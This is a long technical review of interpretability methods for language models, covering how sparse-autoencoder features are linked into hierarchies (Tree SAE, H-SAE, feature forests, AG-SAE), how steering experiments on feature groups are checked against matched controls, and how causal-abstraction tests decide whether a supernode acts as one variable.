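To find parents and children in a finished dictionary, researchers usually rely on activation coverage, the rule that a parent should be active whenever its child is. Every mention of a corgi is a mention of a dog, so a "dog" feature should be active wherever a "corgi" feature is. The score for a parent p and a child c is

coverage(p, c) = (tokens where both are active) / (tokens where c is active)

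and the researcher links the pair if the score passes a threshold. But a feature that is active on 90% of tokens will pass as the parent of almost anything. The counts below are invented, for a "corgi" feature that is active on 1,000 of a million tokens.

| Candidate parent | Tokens where active | Shared with "corgi" | Coverage | Coverage ÷ share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, very common | 900,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 1 |
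| "Dog", partly absorbed | 10,000 | 850 | 0.85 | 85 |

Any threshold low enough to accept "dog" also accepts the unrelated feature. Dividing the score by how often the candidate is active overall, as in the last column, separates them. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, used a threshold of 0.9 on image features and a cruder fix. They deleted any feature whose children made up at least 5% of the dictionary, which could also delete a parent that really is broad.

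### A false child

Correcting for frequency doesn't remove every false link. *Tree SAE* describes a feature in GPT-2 Small that responds to words such as "today" and "morning" and doesn't activate especially often. Activation coverage still identifies a feature for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" as one of its children, because the time feature is weakly active on those words and coverage counts any activation above zero.

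*Tree SAE* therefore adds a reconstruction condition, which requires both decoder vectors to point towards the child's concept. If **d**\* is the direction of that concept, and all vectors have length 1, the score is

min(**d**\* · **d**_child, **d**\* · **d**_parent)

If "corgi" is the sum of a "dog" direction and a perpendicular direction for what is special about corgis, "dog" has a dot product of 0.71 with "corgi", as does the other direction, so the "dog" and "corgi" pair passes. The time feature's direction overlaps little with the one for political parties, so that pair fails.

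The researchers estimate **d**\* by training a linear probe to distinguish the tokens that activate the child from all others. Because the probe depends on the child's own activations, the condition tests whether the parent contributes to whatever the child detects, not whether the child detects anything meaningful.

The reconstruction condition isn't enough by itself either. Another child of the time feature responds to "Monday", but its probe is closer to a feature for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" than to the time feature, so using the condition alone would assign it the wrong parent.

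### Building the tree into the dictionary

A Tree SAE arranges its features in two or four layers and gives each feature either one parent in an earlier layer or none. A gate sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive, which guarantees perfect coverage. The loss sums the reconstruction errors after each layer, much as a Matryoshka dictionary does for its prefixes. The researchers derive that the gate and this loss together push a parent's vector towards its children's concepts, but they acknowledge that the trained trees still contain links that fail the reconstruction condition.

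Every few thousand training steps, the program moves child features that have stopped activating to the parents with the most accumulated error per child. A moved feature then has to learn something useful within the cases where its new parent is active. For these features, the link exists before the child has a meaning, so the tree influences what they learn to represent.

For the main comparison, the researchers trained dictionaries of about 24,000 features on GPT-2 Small. They sampled 100 parents from each dictionary and counted a link as valid if the decoder vectors of both parent and child were among the five closest to the child's probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more valid links than ordinary, Matryoshka or matching-pursuit dictionaries. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to cover different cases. These results are fair evidence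 that the training works as designed, but weaker evidence of a hierarchy in GPT-2, because the test applies a definition that the loss was built to satisfy.

### H-SAE and the feature forest

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, fix the shape of the tree in advance. Their H-SAE has a top-level dictionary in which every feature has its own small dictionary of, for example, 16 children. The small dictionary runs only when its parent is active, and at most one child per parent can be active at a time:

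**x** ≈ Σ (parent's contribution + contribution of its one active child)

The design follows a 2024 finding by Park and colleagues that language models represent "corgi" as "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The child feature therefore only has to represent the difference.

On Gemma 2-2B, H-SAEs reconstructed activations better than ordinary dictionaries with the same number of top-level features, with little extra computation. Absorption increased more slowly as the dictionary grew. The features were also less language-specific. For the last token of an English sentence and its French translation, the two sets of eight most active features differed by 8.4 members on average, compared with 9.8 for an ordinary dictionary.

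None of these results tests the parent and child links. The evidence for them is mainly examples, such as a "marriage" feature with children for divorce and engagement. In another example, "Stanford" is a child of "Bay Area", although Stanford is associated with the Bay Area rather than a more specific kind of it.

Grandien and colleagues tested the links on image models, and H-SAE did badly. They measured a feature's specificity by the similarity of the images that activate it, and found that children were almost always less specific than their parents. For example, a parent for kitchens and living rooms had children with no clear connection to either. The main problem was that many children had no coherent meaning. Their H-SAE had only 361 parents, far fewer than the H-SAEs for Gemma, so the language version may be better.

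In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) let the links change during training. They train four dictionaries together, ranging from 2,048 to 16,384 features, and link each feature to the most similar one in the next smaller dictionary. They recompute the links every 5,000 steps and leave the 20% of features least similar to their closest match without a parent. The links form a forest, which is a collection of separate trees.

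An extra loss term penalises the difference between a parent's output and the sum of its children's outputs. Training also replaces some parents with their children at random, to make the two interchangeable. A child in the forest therefore repeats its parent's content in finer detail, whereas an H-SAE child adds to it. In one tree, a broad feature for time divides into daily and longer timescales, and the daily branch divides again into "today" and "tonight", the word "day", and parts of the day.

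In Gemma-2-2B, the parent was active on 76.9% of its child's activations, compared with 66.2% when Luo and colleagues trained the dictionaries separately and linked them afterwards. The loss rewards this agreement, so some improvement was likely. More independent support comes from a language model that saw only the activating text and also judged more of the forest's links to be valid. In Qwen3-4B, however, the parent was active on only 34.7% of its child's activations, compared with 30.9% for separate dictionaries.

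Luo and colleagues also tried requiring every feature to have a parent and, separately, limiting each parent to two children. Both changes made parents and children match less well. The researchers take the worse match under the two-child limit as a sign that concepts in language models naturally have many branches, but a looser constraint usually fits better anyway. Similarly, leaving out the least similar fifth of the features would improve the average match in almost any data.

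### Features with several parents

In all three designs, a child has at most one parent. Grandien and colleagues found this too restrictive for links identified after training. In an ordinary dictionary for the image model CLIP, 3,011 links connected 2,120 features. About 160 of these features had no parent, and the others had roughly 1.5 parents each on average.

Some of these links reflect the model's representation but not a hierarchy of concepts. In another dictionary for CLIP, which learned from images with captions, a "pool" feature had children for swimming pools and billiards tables. These links probably follow the model's representation, because the captions use the word "pool" for both.

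*When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, September 2026) introduced AG-SAE, a dictionary whose features can have no parent, one or several. One child feature in Gemma-2-2B responds to references to an appellant in a lawsuit. Its three parents respond to expressions about appellate courts, to words such as "appeal", and to the parties in a case. A tree allows each feature only one parent, so it would have to drop two of these links. All three parents were active on 442 of the child's 484 activations. The child was active on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three parents were active, but on at most 38% of the tokens that activated each parent.

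AG-SAE scores whole sets of parents, because links that look plausible separately may be redundant together. It asks how much of the child's contribution the parents' combined contribution matches:

score = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared size of the child's contribution)

Suppose the child's contribution has three equal, perpendicular parts: one matching parent A, one matching parent B and one unique to the child. A alone scores 0.33, and A and B together score 0.67. Adding an equally strong but unrelated feature to that pair lowers the score to 0.33. The program accepts a set only if it scores clearly higher than every smaller set within it and every rival set of the same size. For the appellant feature, all three parents together scored 0.55, the best pair 0.45 and the best single parent 0.25.

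Together, the parents must also pass an activation coverage test, and the child must improve the reconstruction beyond what the parents provide. A child would therefore fail if its parents matched it perfectly.

After building a graph, AG-SAE uses it to train the dictionary further. It moves content that a child has absorbed back to the parents, adds features where errors persist, and then infers each feature's parents again. It repeats this cycle until the graph and the features stop changing much.

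Shen and colleagues compared the resulting links with those of other methods on held-out text. They tested whether a link still predicted activations, whether the child added information, and whether a language model judged the labels coherent when the method that produced the link was hidden.

| Method | Coherent, one parent | Coherent, several parents | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
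| AG-SAE | 76.9% | 75.0% | 69.6% |
| Ordinary SAE, linked afterwards | 69.1% | 58.3% | 40.6% |
| Feature forest | 56.9% | – | 51.1% |
| Matryoshka, linked afterwards | 30.4% | 35.0% | 25.4% |
| Tree SAE | 23.3% | – | 18.8% |

The coherence judgments are the fairest comparison because the other two tests resemble the criteria that AG-SAE optimises. For single parents, an ordinary dictionary comes within eight points of AG-SAE and scores higher than the forest, so choosing links carefully seems to matter more than training the dictionary around them. AG-SAE has a larger advantage for several parents. Tree SAE scores low here, unlike in its own published results, and tuning may partly explain the difference. Its developers worked mainly on GPT-2 Small and noted that other settings can help on Gemma-2-2B.

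In AG-SAE's final graph, only 5% of the 30,720 features have more than one parent, and 65% have no links. Some of that 5% may be artifacts of training the dictionary, because sparsity favours combined features such as the "blue square" of Leask and colleagues. Such a feature would fit its two parents well, but the model might never use the combination as a unit. The appellant feature may be one of these artifacts, since it is active almost exactly where all three of its parents are.

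### Testing for an imposed hierarchy

The number of features with a parent rose from 3,125 before AG-SAE used its graph in training to 7,091 after five cycles. The extra links could be real ones that absorption had hidden, or the training could have shaped the features to fit the graph.

As with Matryoshka dictionaries, one way to test whether a method's links follow structure in the data is to train it on artificial data with common and correlated features but no hierarchy. If they do, the method should return few links or none. H-SAE and the forest can't pass this test, because H-SAE always gives every parent the same number of children and the forest always assigns parents to 80% of the features below the top level. For these two, researchers would have to check whether links learned from real activations score much better than links learned from the artificial data.

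The other check is to train twice on the same real activations from different random starts, match the features between the runs, and count how many links reappear. If 60% of features have a match, and matches are independent, only 36% of links will have both features matched. Researchers should compare the number of links that reappear with the number expected by chance, which they can estimate by shuffling the links.

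The main experiments on these methods don't fully include either check. Shen and colleagues came closest to the first with an artificial dataset of 24 features, in which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. AG-SAE recovered every parent set, gave no parent to the eight features without one, and rejected 32 plausible but false sets. Tree SAE and the forest each recovered only two of the eight single-parent sets, although a tree can represent those. But two thirds of the features had parents, and each child was active only when all its parents were, which suits AG-SAE's criteria. The result doesn't show what AG-SAE would do with correlated features that have no hierarchy.

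Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, used artificial data that would suit the test. The data have 256 features in 128 pairs, and the share of pairs that are nested, with a parent and a child, ranges from none to all. Plascencia trained only ordinary sparse autoencoders, and none of 200 runs recovered the full set of features, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect. Changing the share of nested pairs made almost no difference. A test for imposed links therefore has to confirm that the dictionary found the true features, because otherwise the links can't be judged correct or incorrect. It should also keep feature frequencies constant. In these data, a child becomes 32 times rarer when its pair is nested, so a change in the links could come from rarity alone.

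For the second check, Grandien and colleagues trained each kind of dictionary three times. The ordinary dictionary for CLIP had 2,120 linked features on average, with a standard deviation of 42, and the number of links was similarly steady. H-SAE had 5,776 links in every run because its design fixes the number. The comparison covered totals and did not match individual links, so their conclusion that the learned structures are not sensitive to the training process is too strong.

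## Testing a group by steering it against matched controls

If a group of features represents Texas, amplifying it should push the model towards answers about Texas. This shift alone is weak evidence, because any large change to many features affects the output in some way. The researcher also needs to know what a similar change to unrelated features would do.

Steering with unrelated directions or features often has measurable effects. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that a random direction at high strength shifted the behaviour under study by 6.6 to 7.8 percentage points, although the chosen direction shifted it much more. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), which examines model personas, 15% to 31% of random directions had a consistent effect on the output, compared with 74% to 79% of real features. Random features can also have the larger effect. At one token position in *From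 Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), they moved the margin between multiple-choice answers by an average of 0.237, while the selected SAE features moved it by 0.154.

### Probe prompts and signatures

Birardi and Paulo (2026) tested their groups against two kinds of control in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (a revised version of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*). They started from an attribution graph for Gemma-2-2B. A language model picked out the main concepts in the prompt and wrote four or five short sentences about them, called probe prompts. For the Dallas question, these included "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas".

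The program measures each feature on every probe and summarises the results in a few numbers, called a cross-prompt activation signature. The signature records where the feature is most active and whether those peaks fall on content words or function words such as "is" and "the". The program then tries a fixed list of rules in order and assigns the feature a role using the first rule that fits.

| Role | Rule |
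|---|---|
| Dictionary | At least 80% of probes have the same peak token, and there is only one peak token |
| Say X | The feature is in layer 7 or later, at least 90% of peaks are on function words, and the highest activation on a function word exceeds the highest on a content word by at least half the overall maximum |
| Relationship | Activation is spread across the text: the median of (peak − average) / peak is below 0.45 |
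| Concept | The feature is in layers 0 to 3, or at least half of its peaks are on content words, or it misses the "half the maximum" condition for Say X |

One feature in layer 20 shows why a single prompt isn't enough to classify a feature. On the Dallas question it is active only on "is", so it looks like a detector for that word. But on a probe that ends "for a state is the capital city", its activation reaches about 63 on "the", just before "capital". Because its peaks fall on different function words, it fails the dictionary rule, and the program classifies it as a "Say X" feature. The program then searches up to seven tokens ahead for a content word and names the feature "Say (capital)".

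Birardi and Paulo describe "capital" as the feature's consistent target. But the feature also has an activation of 26 on "is" in "The capital city of Texas is Austin", where the next word is the name of a capital. The feature may therefore promote the names of capitals as well as the word "capital".

Features with the same role and name form a group. In the Dallas graph, 458 of 1,182 features fall into eight groups. However, the names depend on the probes. Fifteen features that belong to "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph belong to "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph, and four move from "Texas" to "California". Birardi and Paulo count these as appropriate changes, but a feature that gets both names is unlikely to be specific to either state.

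### Swapping one entity for another

Birardi and Paulo test the groups by trying to replace one answer with another. On a prompt about Fort Wayne, Indiana, they multiply the Indiana features by −2 and add the Minnesota features at 20 times their original strength. The swap succeeds if the model names Saint Paul instead of Indianapolis. They let attention change, so agreement isn't guaranteed as it is when attention is frozen.

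Each swap can use groups from one or more of three fields: the city in the prompt, the unnamed state and the capital. This gives seven combinations. The other domains have the same structure. The task is to name a book's author from one of its characters, a company's founder from a product, or a painter's first name from a painting.

The first control is a random set of features, with the same number in each layer as the labelled set, drawn from outside every group that matches a concept in the domain. The second adds the most influential features in the graph until their total influence equals that of the labelled set, which usually takes fewer features. The random control does not match the labelled set's total influence, and neither control matches the size of the resulting change in the residual stream.

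The table gives the percentage of successful swaps. The first column of results counts a swap as successful if any combination worked, and the next two use one combination for the whole domain.

| Domain | Pairs | Any combination | Best fixed combination | All three fields | Random control | Influence control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 72.8 | 43.6 | 31.5 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Books | 90 | 77.8 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
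| Products | 132 | 41.7 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The labelled groups clearly beat both controls in the first three domains, but the evidence for paintings is weak. The influence control covers only 56 of the pairs. On those, the labelled groups succeeded 16.1% of the time and the control 7.1%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). One likely reason for the weak result is that the answer is a first name such as "Claude" or "Pablo", which has many associations besides the painter.

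### How much the choice of combination adds

The 72.8% success rate depends on choosing the best combination of fields separately for each pair of states. Using all three fields was best in only 15% of cases. Birardi and Paulo also searched for a better strength when a swap failed at the default, but with the combination already chosen, this raised the success rate only from 69.8% to 72.8%.

The random control gets three sets of features and the same search over strengths, but it doesn't get seven combinations. Extra attempts alone probably don't explain the gap on US states. The highest success rate that Birardi and Paulo give for a single random set is 4.6%, and seven independent attempts at that rate would succeed about 28% of the time. (That rate also conflicts with the 0.7% in the table. The best of three sets can't succeed less often than the average set, so the two figures must come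 from different scoring rules.)

A more serious problem with the influence control is that it is tried in only one combination, while the groups are tried in seven. In an earlier version of a test with Texas as the target, Birardi and Paulo gave the most influential features the same labels as their groups, so that both could be tried in the same seven combinations. The top 21, 100 and 200 features then succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82% of the source states, compared with 6%, 12% and 2% when each set was left undivided.

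The difference suggests that much of the labelled groups' advantage comes from being able to leave features out, although Birardi and Paulo regard the undivided sets as the fair control. The labels may contain real information about which features to omit, or the advantage may come only from having seven attempts instead of one. Dividing the most influential features into three arbitrary fields and testing all seven combinations would help separate these explanations.

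Leaving features out of the steering matters most for books. Steering only the book and author groups succeeded in 66.7% of swaps, but also steering the character groups lowered this to 5.6%. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that a group's label is wrong, because the character groups may represent the character accurately and still interfere with the new answer.

A working group can also appear to fail when steered at the wrong strength. The successful strengths in the search clustered around 2.4 and 6.9, well below the default of 20. In a swap from Ohio to Oklahoma, the default made the model output a fragment of programming code, but the swap succeeded at a strength of 5. Increasing the strength to between 50 and 200 turned none of 80 near misses into successes.

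### Removing an answer is easier than replacing it

Random sets often removed the original answer more reliably than the labelled groups. With all three fields at the default strength, the original answer disappeared in 64% of labelled swaps on books, compared with 88% of random ones. The figures were 64% and 87% on products, and 38% and 74% on paintings. The labelled groups removed it more often only on US states, by 93% to 83%.

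A test that checks only whether the original answer becomes less likely can make an arbitrary set of features look important. Producing a particular new answer is much harder, because the added features have to make that answer more likely than every alternative.

### Comparison with human groups

Only the Dallas graph in these tests has published human groups, so Birardi and Paulo used Texas as the target and the other 49 states as sources. Steering with their automatic groups produced "Austin" for 40 states, and steering with the human groups did so for 38. The difference is too small to favour either method. The comparison also tests only the groups of features to add, because both conditions used automatic groups for the features to suppress.

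The human groups needed an average of about 4 features per swap, compared with 97 for the automatic groups, so many members of the automatic groups may be unnecessary. In one product test with Facebook as the target, however, only the full set of 67 features worked. Using just the most influential one, three, five or ten features failed at every strength.

When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels on the human groups, no swap succeeded, even though they also tried seven combinations and searched over strengths for this control. This is evidence that repeated attempts alone aren't enough to make a swap succeed. But the shuffled sets had less than a third of the influence of the correctly labelled ones, so the comparison isn't fully matched.

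### Stricter controls

A random direction may be too weak a control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a direction for one task with equally large directions for other tasks. In a Llama model, the task's own direction had an effect of 0.824, and none of the others exceeded 0.085. In a Qwen model, the task's own direction had an effect of 0.544, but three of the others had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. A random direction had an effect of only 0.175, so a researcher who used no other control would have wrongly concluded that the effect was specific to the task.

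The swaps between US states partly meet this stricter standard, because the same procedure has to produce a different capital for each target. But they don't test the boundaries between groups, because most of the successful swaps steer several groups together. Merging "Texas" with "Say (Texas)" would leave many of these swaps unchanged.

Controls can also match the amount of distortion that steering causes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three features of Qwen3-1.7B with labels such as "philosophy of mind" and "wonder". Suppressing any one of them at the same setting left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three filled 7 of 72 outputs with placeholder text. Random directions that distorted the residual stream equally did this in 6 of 2,400 outputs. The damage therefore depends on the directions as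 well as the amount of distortion. The result also casts doubt on the labels, which give no reason to expect broken recipes.

### Roles and the limits of the claim

Birardi and Paulo checked whether their four roles match natural divisions in the signatures of about 8,000 features. Three ways of choosing the number of clusters gave 8, 10 and 13, and the roles combine features that the clustering separates. The dictionary role, for example, includes features with a single peak token as well as early-layer features that the program puts there by default. The rules are fairly stable, since changing a threshold by 10% altered the role of at most 1.5% of the features.

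Birardi and Paulo conclude that the roles are a deliberate simplification of a finer structure. Agreement between the rules and four automatic clusters was 0.51, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Some agreement was likely, because the clusters and the rules use much the same measurements.

They also limit their claims about the swaps to the effects of steering. They don't claim to have identified the variables that the model computes with, which would require testing whether each group acts as a single variable. They didn't compare their groups with those produced by other methods, such as ADAG or annotation by a language model. All four domains involve two-step factual questions in English, and all the experiments use one model.

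### Random networks and random dictionaries

Steering is usually a harder test than describing when a feature is active. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), several AI agents found features that distinguished two sets of texts almost perfectly, but very few of these features steered the model reliably.

A control experiment by Heap and colleagues helps explain why features from random networks can score well on descriptions. When they gave each token in the trained model a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell close to chance. A random network can therefore produce features that are easy to describe as long as each token keeps a consistent representation. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve or strengthen.

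The paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The revised title makes a narrower claim about the metrics, and according to the text, dictionaries may still capture more from a trained model than from a random one.

A network with random weights doesn't know any state capitals, so a successful swap can't come only from structure in the text. But the dictionary could still be arbitrary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained model but made parts of the dictionary random. One of their tests, which resembles an entity swap, transfers feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French.

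Ordinary dictionaries scored between 0.72 and 0.74 on this test. Dictionaries whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points did about as well, at 0.73. Under that constraint, a direction of length 1 could still have a learned component of length 0.6. Dictionaries with fixed random directions scored only 0.57 to 0.62, which suggests that learning the directions helps.

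Even that score is high for random directions. The test trains a mask to choose which features to transfer, and training can probably find a useful set among tens of thousands of features in almost any dictionary. Choosing the best of seven combinations is a much smaller search, but it carries a similar risk. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict on SAEs. They didn't test transcoders, so running probe prompting on a partly random transcoder would be a useful control.

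Chanin gives another reason to be cautious about scores for whole dictionaries. He recommends dropping two of the benchmarks, and he found that scores on the others vary more between runs on the same dictionary than researchers had assumed.

### A checklist for steering tests

1. **Choose the settings first.** Fix the groups, the combination of fields and the scoring rule, choose the strength on one set of prompts, and report results on another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for seven behaviours in four models, and the effects on new data closely followed the original ones, with a rank correlation of 0.945.
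2. **Predict a specific new output.** Count the loss of the original answer separately.
3. **Match the controls.** Use sets with the same number of features, layers, influence and size of push, and give them as many attempts as the labelled group. Include groups with a different meaning. Raj also used control directions that disturbed unrelated outputs by the same amount.
4. **Try several strengths and read the outputs.** Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that features need different strengths, which the dictionary's geometry partly predicts. The apparent meaning can change too. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer", the model replaced its disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of the outputs were fully coherent.
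5. **Remove the group as well as amplifying it.** The two tests can disagree. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found dictionary features in a small artificial model that could steer a concept precisely, although ablating them had no effect on it.
6. **Repeat the test with another dictionary.** Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, found that the effect of removing a feature for a single word depends on which family of dictionaries it comes from, even when the underlying model is the same.

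## Testing whether a group acts as a single causal variable

Drawing a supernode as one box with one value implies that later parts of the model respond only to that value. Steering can't establish this, because a group can push the model towards "Austin" even if its members have different effects elsewhere. For the group to act as a single variable, any two settings of its members that give it the same value must have the same effects on everything downstream.

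*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) calls this the abstract invariance condition and illustrates it with a vote. One hundred people vote on a law, and an analyst records only the number of yes votes. If the law passes whenever more than half vote yes, this total is enough, because 60 yes votes have the same effect whoever cast them. If only the first voter's choice counts, a total of 60 is compatible with either result. Whether the total is enough also depends on which effect is being predicted. It may predict whether the law passes, but not a newspaper headline reporting how the first voter voted.

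Their medical example is closer to a badly formed supernode. HDL cholesterol lowers the rate of heart disease and LDL cholesterol raises it, so "total cholesterol" has no definite effect. Merging the features that promote "Austin" with those that suppress it creates the same problem. Sometimes a different summary of the same group fixes this. If the two effects add, a weighted difference between LDL and HDL would predict heart disease where the sum doesn't.

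A group that fails the condition can still have a steady average effect on one set of prompts. Xia and Bareinboim describe two cheap insurance plans, one that leads to 90% of claims being approved and one that leads to 10%. If a company sells the better plan four times as often as the worse one, the approval rate for its cheap plans is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. At a company with the opposite mix, the rate is 26%. Similarly, a supernode's measured effect may not carry over to prompts that activate a different mix of its members.

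### When one number is enough

The direct effects in an attribution graph are linear, so an analyst can check the condition on a table of weights, with a row for each member and a column for each target. In an invented example, three members affect two targets with weights (2, 1), (4, 2) and (1, 0.5). Every row is a multiple of (2, 1). If the members' activations are a₁, a₂ and a₃, the analyst can replace them with

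s = a₁ + 2a₂ + 0.5a₃

and the targets receive 2s and s. A second group has two members with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its summary is the plain total of their activations.

| Group | Activations | Summary | Target 1 receives | Target 2 receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Three members | 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Two members | 4, 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Two members | 0, 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

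A different weighting wouldn't make the second group act as a single causal variable. If the targets receive t₁ and t₂, the members' activations must have been (2t₁ − t₂)/3 and (2t₂ − t₁)/3. Each pair of activations therefore has a different pair of effects, so a summary that predicts both targets has to preserve both activations.

The general condition for a group to act as a single causal variable is that its weight table has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row. With n members, there are n − 1 independent ways to change the activations while keeping a weighted total fixed. None of these changes may affect any target, so the group affects the targets only through that total. If the rank is two, describing the group's effect on the targets takes two numbers.

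With only one target, every table has rank one, so every group passes. For example, the neurons that favour 158 pass if the analyst watches only that logit. Each target the analyst adds makes the test stricter, including targets that pruning removed from the graph.

Real weights will rarely have a rank of exactly one, and an average measure of fit can hide large errors. If the activations of the two-member group vary independently and by equal amounts, their total accounts for 90% of the variation in what the targets receive. But in the last two rows of the table, the total predicts 6 for both targets, when one receives 8 and the other 4.

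Members must also not influence one another through anything outside the group. Xia and Bareinboim rule out groups where this can happen. In a supernode that spans many layers, such as the "Texas" supernode of Hanna and colleagues, an early member could affect a feature outside the group that then affects a late member. Setting the whole group to a fixed value would cut that path.

*Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (Massidda and Magliacane, 2024) characterises how the low-level weights and the summary together determine the weights between groups in the higher-level model. In the three-member example, once the analyst has chosen s, the weights onto the two targets must be 2 and 1.

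*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) proves a related result for systems in which every influence passes through a small number of intermediate factors. These factors form a valid higher-level model, and an algorithm can look for them without a hypothesis about what they mean. But the result depends only on which connections exist, not on their strength. Both groups in the table connect every member to both targets, so the pattern of connections can't distinguish the group that needs one number from the group that needs two.

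### Swapping values between prompts

This test is based on causal abstraction, a general theory in which two causal models are equivalent if matching interventions have matching effects. Here, the two models are a neural network and a simpler algorithm that might describe it. Atticus Geiger and colleagues first applied the theory to neural networks in 2021.

The usual experiment is an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs called the base and the source. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) illustrates it with addition. The algorithm under test adds the units digits and the tens digits separately and has a variable for whether to carry a 1. The base is 27+64, which needs a carry, and the source is 18+11, which doesn't. If the algorithm runs on the base but takes the carry variable from the source, its answer falls from 91 to 81. The researcher then runs the network on the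 base, sets the part that supposedly holds the carry to its value from the source, and checks whether the network also answers 81.

Interchange intervention accuracy summarises many such experiments:

accuracy = (pairs on which network and algorithm agree after the swap) / (all pairs)

The score needs a baseline because a part with no influence still scores 67% if two thirds of the pairs have the same carry value in base and source. Using two separate scores avoids this problem, one for pairs that should change the answer and one for pairs that should leave it unchanged.

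Both kinds of pair are useful for testing a "Texas" group. Swapping in the group's value from a prompt about Oakland should change "Austin" to "Sacramento", if the group also includes the features that represent California. Swapping in its value from a prompt about Houston should leave "Austin" in place. A group that represents the city as well as the state could pass the first test and fail the second. Ablations, such as the knockouts of heuristic types, set the group to only one artificial value and can't distinguish such a group from one that represents only the state.

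Interchange interventions also differ from most entity swaps because they use the members' actual values without amplifying them. The digit swaps by Baeumel and colleagues were interchange interventions, so their success rates are interchange accuracies for groups of neurons.

A high score still supports only a limited claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal of harmful requests as an example. If replacing an activation changes how often a model refuses, then interventions there affect refusal under the conditions tested. The result doesn't establish that the activation is the model's refusal mechanism, or that replacing it will have the same effect on new attempts to get around refusals.

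### Learning where the variable is

A model may store a variable in a direction that doesn't line up with any neuron or feature. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues published in 2024, looks for such directions. It learns a rotation of the activation vector, exchanges one or more of the rotated coordinates between base and source, and rotates back. For a single direction **u** of length 1, the new vector is

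**h**_new = **h**_base + [**u** · (**h**_source − **h**_base)] **u**

Training adjusts **u** so that the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. The researcher then measures accuracy on new pairs. Feucht and colleagues used the same idea to find the small subspace that carries sums in Llama.

DAS can show that some direction in a layer behaves like "the state", but that direction may combine hundreds of features that no analyst would have grouped. The supernode swap instead tests a list of features that the analyst fixed beforehand.

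### A procedure for a supernode

No single published method covers the whole condition, but its parts suggest a sequence of tests.

1. Compute the weight table. The edges of the graph are enough, because each is a weight multiplied by the sender's activation, and scaling a row doesn't change whether it is a multiple of another. Include the edges that pruning removed. If the table is far from rank one, split the group or describe it with more than one number.
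2. Swap the whole group between prompts. Use the members' real values, and include sources that should change the answer and sources that should not.
3. Change the mix of members while holding the weighted total fixed. In the three-member example, lowering the second activation by 0.5 and raising the first by 1 leaves s unchanged. Nothing downstream should respond.
4. Compare every downstream target with its predicted value, including features outside the diagram. Let attention vary in at least one version of the test, since the graph holds it fixed.
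5. Repeat the tests on matched groups with other meanings, and on prompts that played no part in forming the group.

Published experiments on supernodes, such as the California swap, mostly resemble the second step. The third step can expose failures that these experiments miss. Suppose a researcher weakens the "Texas" feature for law and government and strengthens a purely geographical "Texas" feature by an equivalent amount. The model might still be just as likely to answer "Austin", even though a later feature for courts becomes weaker. The group would then act as a single variable for the question about capitals but not for the model as a whole.

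The choice of prompts limits what these tests can detect. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised, so they behave differently only near a magnet. Similarly, two features may seem interchangeable until a prompt activates a target that takes input from only one of them.

### Features, coordinates and learned directions

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares how well different units carry causal variables. It uses four tasks: working out who receives something in a sentence, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Each method is given a variable from a proposed algorithm and must find the part of a model that holds it. The benchmark scores the method by interchange interventions, using fixed pairs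 of inputs and a private test set.

DAS did best, and features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than the plain coordinates of the model's activation vectors. Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but they are not the MLP units that ADAG groups. DAS's lead is unsurprising, because it trains on examples labelled with the variable and SAEs do not. The SAE result is more damaging for work on supernodes. If dictionary features were ready-made parts of the model's variables, a selection of them should carry a variable better than a selection of coordinates.

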